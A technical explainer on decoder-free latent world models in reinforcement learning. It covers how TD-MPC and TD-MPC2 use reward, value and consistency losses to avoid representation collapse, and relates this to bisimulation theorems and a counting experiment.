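# Reward and value prediction as a safeguard against collapse in decoder-free world models

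## Latent world models without a decoder, and how they can collapse

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its behaviour by acting and collecting rewards. Some agents use a world model, a learned predictor of what each action will lead to, to compare plans before carrying one out. A latent world model predicts short vectors that a network computes from observations, rather than the observations themselves. A decoder-free world model is trained without turning those vectors back into images. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) introduced TD-MPC, an agent that controls simulated robots using a decoder-free world model. Its successor, TD-MPC2, also uses one.

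A world model without a decoder doesn't have to reconstruct images, which saves a lot of work but also removes a safeguard. A network that only has to predict its own vectors can succeed by producing the same vector for every input. Researchers call this "collapse" and often credit the agent's reward and value predictions with preventing it.

### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, and the environment moves to a next state s′ and returns a reward r = R(s, a), a single number. The reward function R defines the task. A robot arm pushing a block across a table might receive 1 while the block sits on a marked spot and 0 otherwise. Moving the spot gives a different task in the same physical world.

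The agent's aim is a high discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value function Q(s, a) gives the discounted return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Two states that both pay nothing now can therefore differ in value, because the block is nearly at the spot in one and far away in the other.

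Agents commonly estimate Q by temporal-difference learning. The value of a state and action should equal the reward just received plus γ times the value of the next state and action, so training moves Q(s, a) toward r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's action in s′. This target itself includes an estimate, Q(s′, a′).

An agent rarely observes the state directly. It receives an observation o, such as a camera image, and computes a vector from it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing this vector with the environment's state. A single image does not show velocities, for example, so TD-MPC stacks three consecutive frames when it works from images. The algebra below assumes that an observation, stacked if necessary, determines the state.

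### Planning without leaving the latent space

In Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which a cart must keep a pole upright, one colour image of the scene contains 720,000 numbers, according to *JEPA for RL* (Kenneweg, Kenneweg and Hammer, 2025). The physical state takes only four: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

An encoder network h maps an observation o to a latent state z = h(o), a vector the agent uses to predict and plan. Kenneweg and colleagues used a latent state of 64 numbers. A second network, the latent dynamics d, predicts the next latent state d(z, a) from the current state z and an action a. Two smaller networks, the reward head and the value head, use a latent state and an action to predict immediate reward and expected discounted return, respectively.

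With these parts in place, planning is a matter of trying out action sequences. TD-MPC encodes the current observation once and samples 512 candidate sequences, each five actions long by default, from a probability distribution. (A few more come from a learned policy.) For each candidate it applies d again and again, which yields a chain of predicted latent states, and scores the chain by

R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γᴴQ(z_H, a_H)

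R is the reward head, and the final term, from the value head, estimates the return beyond the planning horizon H. The agent shifts the sampling distribution toward the 64 best candidates and samples again, for six rounds in total. It then executes only the first action of the resulting plan and plans again from the new observation. Engineers call this model predictive control, and the constant replanning limits the effect of prediction errors.

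Everything between the first encoding and the chosen action happens in latent space, so if the encoder has discarded a difference between two situations, search cannot recover it.

### Why designers drop the decoder

A decoder is a network that maps a latent state back to an observation. PlaNet and Dreamer, two world-model agents, train a decoder together with the encoder and penalise differences between the reconstructed and real images. This provides a rich training signal at every step. It also rules out collapse, because a decoder that always receives the same vector can only output one image, so its error stays large as long as the real images differ.

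Training with a reconstruction loss can make the encoder use its capacity on details that are irrelevant to the task. Kenneweg and colleagues point out that the loss weights every pixel equally, so in Cart Pole a patch of white background matters as much as a patch of the pole. The reconstruction can then have a crisp background but a blur where the moving parts should be. Hansen, Wang and Su make the same complaint about shading and other task-irrelevant visual detail. In *TD-MPC2* (2023), Hansen, Su and Wang add that predicting raw observations over long horizons is difficult, and that doing it well does not necessarily lead to good control. Decoding high-dimensional observations also takes a lot of computation, as *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) notes in its account of TD-MPC2.

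Experiments give this reasoning only mixed support. *iQRL* (Scannell, Kujanpää et al., 2024) found that adding reconstruction slowed learning on simulated control tasks, and that on one hard task, making a dog-like body run, it could prevent the agent from succeeding at all. An ablation in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found the opposite on a set of long robot-manipulation tasks, where the model improved the policy more with a decoder than without one. The paper's explanation is that planning benefits from a compact latent state while policy learning needs a richer one. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the iQRL result, where the agent learned a policy, did no planning, and still did worse with reconstruction. The two findings are also hard to compare directly because the iQRL agents received compact state vectors,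 while the manipulation model received images.

Either way, something has to take the decoder's place. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as choosing what anchors the latent state. An anchor here means a prediction target that an encoder cannot fit if it gives the same latent state to situations where the target differs. When the target is pixels, the encoder has to preserve nearly everything visible, whether or not it is relevant.

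### The constant encoder

An obvious replacement for the next image is the next latent state. For a recorded transition from observation o, through action a, to observation o′, the consistency loss is

‖d(h(o), a) − h(o′)‖²

that is, the squared distance between the predicted next latent state and the encoding of what actually came next. The difficulty is that the encoder produces both the input to the prediction and the target. Suppose it outputs the same vector c for every observation, and suppose the latent dynamics simply returns its input, so that d(z, a) = z. Then the loss on every transition is

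‖c − c‖² = 0

A squared distance cannot be negative, so this useless model achieves the lowest possible loss on any data. Hlynsson, Schüler and colleagues (2020) explained this in *Latent representation prediction networks* and observed that a planner needs to tell states apart, which the loss does not require.

An informative encoder can match the constant encoder's loss only if everything it records can be predicted exactly from the current latent state and the action. If a lamp in view flickers at random, any encoder that records the flicker will incur some loss, because d makes a single prediction and the lamp may be either on or off. Collapse is also easy to reach by steadily lowering the loss. Halving every latent state of an imperfect model and rescaling the dynamics to match halves all the prediction errors and cuts the loss to a quarter, although the predictions are no more accurate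 relative to the scale of the latent states. Repeating this step shrinks the latent states toward a single point.

In the extreme case, called complete collapse, the encoder gives every observation the same latent state. In dimensional collapse, latent states still differ but span only a few of the available dimensions. The distinction comes from research on image recognition, and *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) shows how to measure it. Jing and colleagues compute the covariance matrix of the vectors that a network produces and look at its singular values, which give the amount of spread along each independent direction. All of these values are zero in complete collapse, but only some are zero in dimensional collapse. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, a method that explicitly pushes the vectors of different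 images apart, and still found that some of its 128 singular values had fallen to zero.

Dimensional collapse is not always a fault. A 64-number latent state for Cart Pole has far more room than the four physical quantities require, and Scannell and colleagues found that dimensional collapse did no harm in some tasks but prevented learning in some of the more complex ones. The harm depends on which differences between states the encoder has lost, and neither a count of dimensions nor the average variance can show this. Kenneweg and colleagues use average variance as a warning sign (it drops below 10⁻⁷ in their collapsed runs), but an encoder that tracked the cart and ignored the pole would still have a variance well above that level.

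A stop-gradient is one of the two standard defences against collapse. Normally, each update on the consistency loss moves the prediction and the target h(o′) toward each other, but a stop-gradient makes the update treat the target as a fixed vector and move only the prediction. TD-MPC2 uses a stop-gradient in its consistency loss.

A target network is a slowly updated copy of a network that computes the prediction targets. After each training step, its parameters θ⁻ move a small fraction ζ of the way toward the current parameters θ:

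θ⁻ ← (1 − ζ)θ⁻ + ζθ

*JEPA for RL* sets ζ = 0.01, so the copy trails the original by roughly a hundred updates and the targets cannot shift abruptly to match the latest predictions. TD-MPC also uses a slowly updated copy to compute both its consistency and value targets.

Neither device removes the constant solution. If the encoder and its copy both output c, the loss is still zero and training stays there. The devices do change the path that training takes, which has often been enough to avoid collapse in image recognition. Jing and colleagues count methods that combine a stop-gradient with an extra predictor network among those that avoid complete collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWorldModel* that the theory of why this works remains limited, since training with these devices does not in general minimise any well-defined objective. However, when Kenneweg and colleagues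 trained a Cart Pole encoder on latent prediction alone, with a target network and no gradients through the target, it mapped all inputs to the same vector, though in some cases it recovered with longer training. This shows that a target network does not always prevent collapse, but five runs on one simple task cannot establish how common the failure is.

### Goals given as latent states

A task can be specified by a reward function or by a picture g of the desired outcome, such as a block resting in a new spot. Given a picture, the agent searches for actions that lead to that outcome. The picture's encoding h(g) is a latent goal, meaning a target latent state that counts as reached when the current latent state is close to it. *LeWorldModel* describes a planner of this type. It rolls candidate action sequences forward through the latent dynamics and ranks them by the squared distance ‖z_H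 − h(g)‖² between the final latent state z_H and the goal, smallest first. A new task requires a new picture but no new reward function or retraining.

The agent also needs a rule for deciding when it has arrived. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that pursue their own goals, gives the simplest version, a reward of 1 when the distance falls below some threshold ε and 0 otherwise. Under complete collapse, every observation o satisfies it:

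‖h(o) − h(g)‖ = ‖c − c‖ = 0 < ε

The goal counts as reached at the first observation, before the arm has moved. Planning doesn't help, because the dynamics map c to c and every action sequence ends at distance zero. Pushing the block therefore scores the same as leaving it where it is. A log of latent distances would show perfect performance, and only a measurement made outside the latent space, such as the block's actual position, would reveal the failure.

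Milder losses of information can also mislead the agent, for example when the encoder keeps the arm but drops the block. Even an encoder that preserves the block's position may give it so little weight that it barely affects the distance. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem.

TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 train the encoder with reward and value prediction losses as well as the consistency loss. If the latent state were constant, the reward head could use only the action, so it would make errors wherever the same action earns different rewards in different states. Scannell and colleagues describe reward prediction as a common addition that helps prevent collapse but ties the latent state to one task. However, a goal given as an image can depend on differences between states that never affected reward during training,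 and reward and value prediction may not preserve those differences.

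## How TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 train the latent state

TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 both store past observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer. During training, they repeatedly sample short segments from the buffer and use one combined loss to update the encoder, latent dynamics, reward head and value head together.

### One training step

Suppose a segment shows the robot arm nudging its block toward the marked spot. It consists of observations o₀, o₁, o₂ and so on, with an action aᵢ and a reward rᵢ at each step. The encoder converts the first observation into a latent state, and the latent dynamics produce all the later ones from the actions that the agent actually took:

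z₀ = h(o₀), zᵢ₊₁ = d(zᵢ, aᵢ)

From each zᵢ and aᵢ, the reward head predicts rᵢ and the value head predicts the discounted return. The later observations, from o₁ to the end of the segment, serve only as targets. Training encodes each oᵢ separately and compares the result with the predicted zᵢ.

Backpropagation then computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the total error. The predicted reward at step 2 depends on z₂, which is d(d(h(o₀), a₀), a₁), so the gradient of its error runs back through two applications of the latent dynamics and into the encoder. If the block reaches the spot two steps after o₀, this gradient trains the encoder to record where the block was at o₀, even though the reward was still zero then. Hansen and colleagues designed TD-MPC this way because the planner also feeds the dynamics their own outputs, and small errors build up over several steps.

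The reward and value heads thus learn mostly from predicted latent states rather than encoded ones. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) point out in *EfficientTDMPC* that, as a side effect, the heads learn to compensate when the latent dynamics make a large error. Accurate reward predictions therefore don't guarantee that the predicted latent states match the encoded ones, and only the consistency loss measures that match directly.

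### The two losses

TD-MPC minimises

Σᵢ λⁱ [ c₁(R(zᵢ, aᵢ) − rᵢ)² + c₂(Q(zᵢ, aᵢ) − yᵢ)² + c₃‖d(zᵢ, aᵢ) − h⁻(oᵢ₊₁)‖² ]

with the value target

yᵢ = rᵢ + γQ⁻(zᵢ₊₁, π(zᵢ₊₁))

The sum runs over the steps of the segment. The brackets contain the reward, value and consistency losses, in that order, with weights c₁ = 0.5, c₂ = 0.1 and c₃ = 2. The factor λ = 0.5 halves the weight of each successive step, so the fifth step counts one-sixteenth as much as the first. The policy network π chooses the next action in the value target. A superscript minus marks the target networks of the encoder (h⁻) and the value head (Q⁻), which move 1% of the way toward the current networks at every second update.

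In the formula, yᵢ depends on the predicted latent state zᵢ₊₁, but the paper's pseudocode computes it from the next observation in the replay buffer.

For TD-MPC2, with the weights from its hyperparameter table written in, the loss is

Σᵢ λⁱ [ 0.1 CE(R(zᵢ, aᵢ), rᵢ) + 0.1 CE(Q(zᵢ, aᵢ), qᵢ) + 20‖d(zᵢ, aᵢ) − sg(h(oᵢ₊₁))‖² ]

sg is the stop-gradient and CE is cross-entropy, an error measure for predicted probabilities. TD-MPC2 trains five value heads and keeps a slowly updated copy of each. The value target qᵢ has the same form as yᵢ, but it uses the lower estimate from two randomly chosen copies, because value estimates tend to be too high.

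TD-MPC2 uses cross-entropy because it treats predicting a number as a classification problem. The reward head outputs a probability for each of 101 bins along a logarithmic scale, and the loss is low when the bins nearest the true reward get high probability. The value head works the same way. Hansen and colleagues made this change because squared errors depend on the size of the rewards. If a task's rewards are ten times as large, the same relative error produces a hundred times the loss, and in TD-MPC large rewards made training unstable. Where rewards are small, a squared-error reward loss only weakly trains the encoder to tell states apart, so it gives less protection against collapse. Cross-entropy on a logarithmic scale makes the size of the loss far less sensitive to the units of reward.

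The main differences, using the default settings of each agent, are as follows.

| | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and value loss | squared error | cross-entropy over 101 bins |
| Consistency target | slowly updated encoder | current encoder with a stop-gradient |
| Rollout length H | 5 | 3 |
| Consistency weight | 2 | 20 |
| Reward weight | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value weight | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Latent state | 50 numbers (100 for humanoid and dog bodies), unconstrained | 512 numbers, normalised by SimNorm |
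| Value heads | 2 | 5 |
| Choice of segments | favours those with large value errors | uniform |

The consistency weight is four times the reward weight in TD-MPC and 200 times the reward weight in TD-MPC2. These ratios are not a reliable measure of each loss's relative influence, because the losses have different units. In TD-MPC2, a reward head that spreads its probability evenly over 101 bins has a cross-entropy of ln 101, about 4.6, whereas the consistency loss compares vectors that normalisation keeps close together.

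A constant encoder with matching dynamics has zero consistency loss, whatever the weight on that loss. The rest of the loss comes from reward and value prediction, so in both agents only these two terms make a collapsed encoder score worse than a useful one. The weights matter more when the terms conflict, as they do if the reward depends on whether the randomly flickering lamp is lit. Encoding the lamp's state then lowers the reward loss but raises the consistency loss, so a larger consistency weight makes the encoder more likely to leave the lamp out.

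The discount factor, γ, also affects how much distant rewards contribute to the value target. TD-MPC2 sets γ from the episode length, which gives 0.99 on DMControl, a benchmark of simulated bodies, and 0.95 on Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks. A reward 50 steps away keeps about 61% of its size on DMControl and 8% on Meta-World.

### Which gradients reach the encoder

The reward, value and consistency losses all train the encoder through the predicted latent states, with no gradient flowing through the targets. TD-MPC2 uses a stop-gradient to block it, and its targets change as soon as the encoder does. TD-MPC's targets lag behind because they come from a copy of the encoder that updates more slowly.

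TD-MPC trains its encoder partly with a consistency term that contains no reward, so Hansen and colleagues' description of the latent state as learned purely from rewards is not quite accurate. The consistency term can favour features that don't affect reward if they help predict other features of the latent state.

The policy loss never reaches the encoder. TD-MPC trains its policy network to choose actions with high predicted value, by minimising

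−Σᵢ λⁱ Q(zᵢ, π(sg(zᵢ)))

and this step updates only the parameters of π. TD-MPC2 adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action varied, which encourages exploration, and again updates only the policy. There is a good reason for the restriction. If the policy loss could change the encoder, training could lower it by moving latent states toward regions that the value head rates highly, without improving a single action.

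Policy learning sends no gradient to the encoder, so it doesn't directly train the encoder to separate two states that call for different actions. The encoder has to learn that distinction through the value head, which takes the action as an input and so can assign the same action different values in the two states. The planner also sends no gradient to the encoder and influences it only by choosing the actions that fill the replay buffer.

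### SimNorm

TD-MPC places no limit on the size of its latent states, and its training sometimes diverges. This can happen because gradients pass through the latent dynamics several times and can grow with each pass. If each pass triples a gradient, five passes multiply it by 243. Hansen and colleagues found such exploding gradients in TD-MPC on several DMControl tasks. Learning broke down on two of them, which only require a two-legged body to stand or walk.

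TD-MPC2 addresses the problem with SimNorm, short for simplicial normalisation. It divides the 512 coordinates of the latent state into 64 groups of eight and passes each group through a softmax, which turns any eight numbers x₁, …, x₈ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

gⱼ = exp(xⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ/τ)

The temperature τ, which TD-MPC2 leaves at 1, controls how evenly the total spreads over the group. The encoder and the latent dynamics both end in SimNorm, so encoded and predicted latent states always have the same form. SimNorm bounds their size and favours sparse vectors, in which a few coordinates in each group hold most of the total.

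Hansen and colleagues tested their design choices on three of their hardest tasks (making a dog-like body run, making a humanoid walk and picking up 74 different household objects), with three random seeds each. They also trained larger agents on 80 tasks at once. They report that every choice they tested contributed to performance in both settings, and they call SimNorm essential to stable training. A separate plot shows that gradients explode in TD-MPC but stay steady in TD-MPC2. However, the two agents also differ in their other normalisation layers and their losses, so the plot does not isolate the effect of SimNorm. These tests measured task scores or gradients, not how much the latent states varied between observations, so they do not show whether SimNorm helps against collapse.

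The formula suggests that SimNorm offers only limited protection against collapse. It rules out the simplest way to reduce the consistency loss, scaling all latent states toward zero, because every group must add up to 1. But the softmax works on each latent state separately, so if the encoder feeds it the same 512 numbers for every observation, it returns the same latent state for every observation. If those numbers are all equal, for instance, every coordinate becomes 1/8. That vector satisfies SimNorm's constraint and gives a consistency loss of zero once the dynamics model learns to reproduce it.

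Hansen and colleagues mention this uniform vector as an extreme case that would block all information. They associate it with τ = 0, but in their formula it comes from a very high τ, which makes the values in each group nearly equal. A τ near zero puts all the weight in each group on one coordinate. At τ = 1 the encoder can still produce the uniform vector, though nothing forces it to.

### How the planner uses the predictions

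Both agents score a candidate action sequence by adding its discounted predicted rewards to a terminal value, which is the value head's estimate for the last latent state. They search with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which gives higher-scoring candidates more influence on where it samples next. A candidate with score φ has weight exp(0.5φ), so it has about 2.7 times the influence of a candidate that scores two points lower. To save time, the search starts from the previous plan, shifted by one step.

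Much of TD-MPC's performance comes from the terminal value. Hansen and colleagues tested a planner with a perfect simulator and a ten-step horizon but no value head. It did well at locomotion, where movements that are good in the short term are usually good in the long term too, but tended to fail where rewards were sparse. It also sampled fewer candidates than TD-MPC, which may account for part of the gap. When they cut a trained TD-MPC agent's horizon from five steps to one on a four-legged running task, its performance hardly changed.

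A planner that searches for the highest predicted score also finds action sequences that the model overrates. That may explain a poor result in *stable-worldmodel*, by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), which compared several world models trained on fixed datasets, without the chance to try out their plans and learn from the results. TD-MPC2 succeeded in 12% of trials at pushing a T-shaped block into place, against 94% for LeWorldModel. Maes and colleagues suspect that TD-MPC2's planner picked actions unlike those in the data, for which the model's predictions were wrong. Their implementation of TD-MPC2 worked in the usual setting, where the agent collects its own experience, so the poor result is weak evidence of collapse.

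The planner's score does not involve a distance between latent states. If two states lead to the same predicted rewards and values under every action sequence, merging them in latent space does not affect the planner's choice of actions. An encoder that works well for this planner can therefore still be a poor basis for reaching a latent goal. Under complete collapse, however, even this planner fails visibly, because the scores depend only on the actions and the best-scoring plan is the same wherever the block is.

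### From MuZero to the variants of 2026

TD-MPC's reward and value losses follow MuZero, the 2020 program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. MuZero also plans with latent dynamics and has no decoder, but it trains the dynamics to predict rewards and values without matching predicted latent states to encoded ones. Its tree search needs discrete actions. EfficientZero (2021) added a loss that compares the latent states, and TD-MPC combined a simpler version of that loss with a planner for continuous movements. Hansen and colleagues note that setting c₃ to zero brings TD-MPC closer to MuZero, but this version learned less well in their tests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes TD-MPC2 as combining three lines of research: the planner from one, a learned latent space like Dreamer's but without the decoder, and value prediction as a training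 signal from the line that includes MuZero.

Most recent successors have kept the three-term loss and changed the policy or the planner. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that TD-MPC2's value estimates were 15% too high on a simple hopping body, 231% too high on a trotting dog, and more than 2,000% too high on a running humanoid with hands. They attribute this to the planner choosing the actions stored in the replay buffer while the value head estimates the return of the policy network, which would often act differently. The agent rarely tries the actions that the value head overrates, so the errors persist. Their remedy keeps the policy close to the planner's past actions. It leaves the encoder's losses unchanged, although those losses include a value term whose targets may be badly wrong.

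*Dream-MPC* (2026) replaces random sampling with gradient-based planning, and *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) changes when the agent plans. The latter states the TD-MPC2 loss with consistency targets computed by a slowly updated encoder, as in the original TD-MPC, whereas the TD-MPC2 paper uses the current encoder. Results reported for "the TD-MPC2 loss" may therefore not all come from the same loss.

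Other variants keep the general form of the loss but change how its parts work. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) builds its value targets from several steps of reward instead of one, using model predictions to extend them past the end of the stored segment. Evers and colleagues train several latent dynamics networks side by side and make the reward and value heads work with the predictions of all of them. Together with changes to the planner, this let their agent match BMPC, an earlier TD-MPC variant, with 57% fewer environment steps. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two related methods. Newt extends TD-MPC2 to hundreds of tasks and uses language instructions to tell them apart. MR.Q drops the planner and predicts latent states, rewards and whether an episode is about to end. Predicting the end of an episode also helps prevent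 collapse, since an encoder cannot fit this signal if it merges a state just before a fall with one in which the robot is stable.

*Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest change to the encoder's training. Its agent, DC-MPC, rounds the encoder's output to a fixed set of codes, 15 for each of 512 latent dimensions. The dynamics model predicts a probability for each code, and the consistency loss uses cross-entropy instead of squared distance. DC-MPC also trains its value heads separately, so value errors no longer update the encoder. It roughly matched TD-MPC2 across 80 control tasks and did especially well on those with dog and humanoid bodies.

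Good control evidently doesn't require value gradients in the encoder, at least when the latent state is discrete. Comparing DC-MPC with TD-MPC2 can't show how much those gradients contribute in TD-MPC2, because the agents differ in several other ways and Scannell and colleagues tuned some of DC-MPC's settings for individual tasks. Discrete codes can still collapse. If every observation receives the same code and the dynamics predict it with probability 1, the cross-entropy is −ln 1 = 0. Reward prediction is the only part of DC-MPC's encoder training that a constant code cannot satisfy.

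## Which states reward prediction forces the encoder to keep apart

An accurate reward head rules out complete collapse wherever rewards differ between states, but this guarantee is weak on its own. The head can perfectly predict the robot arm's reward of 1 or 0 from just two latent states, one for the block on the marked spot and one for the block anywhere else. Those two states don't contain enough information for any planner to work out a push.

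The consistency loss makes the requirement much stronger. Suppose one push moves the block onto the spot from position A but not from position B. The two outcomes earn different rewards, so they need different latent states. If A and B shared a latent state, the latent dynamics would have to predict both outcomes from the same input, which is impossible, so A and B need different latent states too, even though both earn 0. The same argument then applies to the positions one push earlier. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a theorem about which states an encoder can merge.

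### Bisimulation

The theorem relies on bisimulation, a way of grouping states that behave alike. Write r(o) for the reward at observation o, and f(o, a) for the observation that follows o after action a. In a deterministic environment, the same observation and action always have the same successor. A bisimulation then divides all observations into groups so that any two members x and y of a group meet two conditions:

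- r(x) = r(y)
- f(x, a) and f(y, a) belong to the same group, for every action a

The second condition applies again to the successors, and to their successors, so x and y earn equal rewards after any sequence of actions. In a random environment, x and y must instead have equal probabilities of moving to each group.

In the Atari game Asteroids, the colours of the asteroids vary at random without affecting play. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses two frames that differ only in these colours as its example of equivalent states. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) describes a grid maze with an exact copy stacked on top, where each move has a 50% chance of switching levels. The copy doubles the number of states, but a planner doesn't need to know which level the agent is on.

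Most environments have several bisimulations. Putting every observation in its own group always meets the conditions, as Castro points out, but merges nothing. The largest bisimulation merges as much as the conditions allow, and two observations are bisimilar if it puts them in the same group. Yu and colleagues construct it by elimination. They first mark every pair of observations with different rewards. They then repeatedly mark every pair that some action turns into a marked pair, until no new pairs appear, and the pairs left unmarked are bisimilar. The process must end because there are only finitely many digital images of a given size.

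This standard is strict because it covers even actions that no sensible agent would take. It also compares actions by name. In one of Castro's examples, two states have the same optimal value but are not bisimilar, because the best action is a in one and b in the other. This strictness is useful for a planner, since an agent that confused the two states would choose badly in one of them.

### The theorem and its proof

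Yu and colleagues study a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that predicts the encoding of one input from the encoding of another. Their model has an encoder h, latent dynamics d and an extra head that predicts a chosen function of the observation. If that function is the reward, the training signals are the same as TD-MPC2's, except that there is no value term. The theorem also holds for any other function, including value, if that function replaces the reward in the definition of bisimulation.

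Assume that the environment is deterministic and that both losses are zero for every observation and action:

d(h(o), a) = h(f(o, a)) and R(h(o)) = r(o)

Then any two observations that are not bisimilar have different latent states.

To prove this, suppose that x and y share a latent state, so h(x) = h(y). Their rewards agree, because

r(x) = R(h(x)) = R(h(y)) = r(y)

and after any action a their successors share a latent state too, because

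h(f(x, a)) = d(h(x), a) = d(h(y), a) = h(f(y, a))

Grouping observations by latent state therefore meets both conditions for a bisimulation. The largest bisimulation merges every pair that any bisimulation merges, so x and y must be bisimilar.

TD-MPC2's reward head also takes the action as an input, but the first line of the proof still holds for each action separately. A stop-gradient makes no difference because the proof uses only the final values of the losses. However, TD-MPC compares its predictions with the output of a target network, a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and the second line holds only once that copy agrees with the encoder.

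Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) had already grouped methods, including TD-MPC, whose latent states predict both the expected reward and the next latent state. Their paper, *Bridging State and History Representations*, linked these two conditions to bisimulation.

### Nine counts from a two-valued reward

Yu and colleagues tested the theorem on 64 × 64 images containing between zero and eight objects. The agent can add or remove one object at a time. All objects in an episode have the same shape and colour, and their positions change at random at every step. The reward is 1 when the image contains exactly four objects and 0 otherwise. A random policy collected 300,000 steps of data. The model reused TD-MPC2's code, but its consistency loss had no stop-gradient and its value head sent no gradient to the encoder. The results depended heavily on which losses trained the encoder:

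| Training signal | Latent states of 256 images |
|---|---|
| reward and consistency | nine clusters, one for each count |
| reward only | about three coarse groups (0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 objects) |
| consistency only | one compact cluster |
| random target and consistency | spread out, but not by count |

In the first case, a separately trained decoder could not recover the objects' shape, colour or position from the latent states, so the encoder had kept little besides the count. The random target was the 256 outputs of a fixed random linear function of the image, which differ between almost any two images. With this target, the decoder recovered the objects' positions and some of their colour and shape.

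A reward with two values can separate nine counts. Images with seven and eight objects both earn 0, but after three removals they contain four and five objects, with rewards 1 and 0. The latent states for four and five must therefore differ. If five and six shared a latent state, removing an object would lead to a single predicted latent state, which could not match both four and five. So five and six must also differ, and the same reasoning separates six from seven and then seven from eight.

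For any two different counts, some sequence of at most four actions leads to different rewards. For example, zero and eight are equally far from four, but four additions turn zero into four and leave eight unchanged. The sequence can be longer than the three-step rollouts on which TD-MPC2 trains, since each step needs only a one-step prediction. Similarly, a reward at one marked spot can force the encoder to keep apart many block positions that all earn 0, as long as some sequence of pushes would lead to different rewards. The encoder may merge two images with the same count, because they never earn different rewards. If the reward is constant, it may merge all states for the same reason.

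The experiment supports the theorem, but Yu and colleagues plotted the moments when the clusters were tightest. At other points in training, the clusters sometimes spread into large blobs. The reward-only run also needed a much smaller learning rate to converge. The model had no stop-gradient, so its collapse under consistency alone doesn't show that TD-MPC2 would collapse without its reward loss.

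### Where the premises fail

The counting environment is not deterministic, since object positions change at random. The prediction still holds because the next count is certain even when the next image is not. The randomness also pushes the encoder to ignore the new positions, an effect the theorem leaves out. As with the randomly flickering lamp, the consistency loss can reach zero only if the encoder does so, which fits the decoder's failure to recover the positions. To fit the random target, however, the encoder must record positions, which keeps the consistency loss above zero. That run lies outside the theorem, and its latent states are a compromise between the two conflicting losses.

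More generally, if m is the average of the possible next latent states, the expected consistency loss splits into two parts:

E‖d(z, a) − h(o′)‖² = ‖d(z, a) − m‖² + E‖h(o′) − m‖²

Better dynamics can remove only the first part. Ni and colleagues show that a stop-gradient at least lets training settle where the prediction equals the average m, but that isn't enough for the proof. Suppose x always leads to a state encoded halfway between two other latent states, and y leads to either of those two with equal probability. The averages match, so x and y can share a latent state despite their different futures.

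Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, proved a counterpart for random environments that the agent observes only partially. They replace the squared error with a comparison between two predictors of the next latent state, one given only the current latent state and action, the other given the whole history. Randomness that neither can predict adds nothing to the loss, but if the encoder has discarded something useful, the second predictor does better and the gap between them adds to the loss. When the gap is zero and the latent state predicts reward as well as the full history does, histories that share a latent state are bisimilar. This result also assumes that the data cover all histories and actions and that a perfect solution exists. The noise in their encoder rules out a perfect solution, so they also prove a graded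 version in which the loss measures how much relevant information is missing. TD-MPC2 uses squared error, so neither version applies to it directly.

Even in a deterministic environment, training may not reach zero loss and can stay far from it for a long time. Gelada and colleagues trained an encoder with reward and latent-prediction losses on DonutWorld, a simple task that rewards an agent for running clockwise around a track. Early in training, the encoder tended to map everything to zero, which made the latent-prediction loss vanish but left the reward loss large. Training moved past this solution after a few thousand updates, but they report that doing so is often much harder in complex environments such as Atari games. Reward prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that training will leave the collapsed solution.

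Zero loss on the recorded data isn't enough either. Suppose the counting data include no removals from images with eight objects. An encoder can then merge seven and eight without increasing the loss, because both give a reward of 0, adding an object to either leads to eight, and the only recorded removals from either start at seven. The model would predict six objects after a removal from eight, and no training example would contradict it.

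Yu and colleagues also prove a version for finite datasets, which protects only pairs whose differences appear in the data. It covers pairs with equal rewards only if the dataset contains the same action from both observations. A robot with continuous actions rarely repeats exactly the same action, so for such a robot this version covers little beyond differences in immediate reward. Whether the encoder separates other states depends on how well the networks generalise across similar actions. Separation also depends on which rewards the data include. In the counting experiment, each episode ran for one step after success because the training data would otherwise never have included a reward of 1.

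Missing data can also keep equivalent states apart. In *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied encoders trained so that latent distances match differences in behaviour. In their example, two states both earn a reward of 0, and the dataset has no transitions from their successors. The encoder can then place the states any distance C apart and their successors C/γ apart with no training error, even if the correct distance is zero. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't collect the transitions that would expose the mistake.

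### No requirement to merge

The theorem prevents the encoder from merging states that are not bisimilar, but in a deterministic environment it does not require bisimilar states to share a latent state. An encoder that copied the whole image could also reach zero loss if the dynamics were accurate enough. The spreading clusters in the counting experiment are therefore consistent with the theorem.

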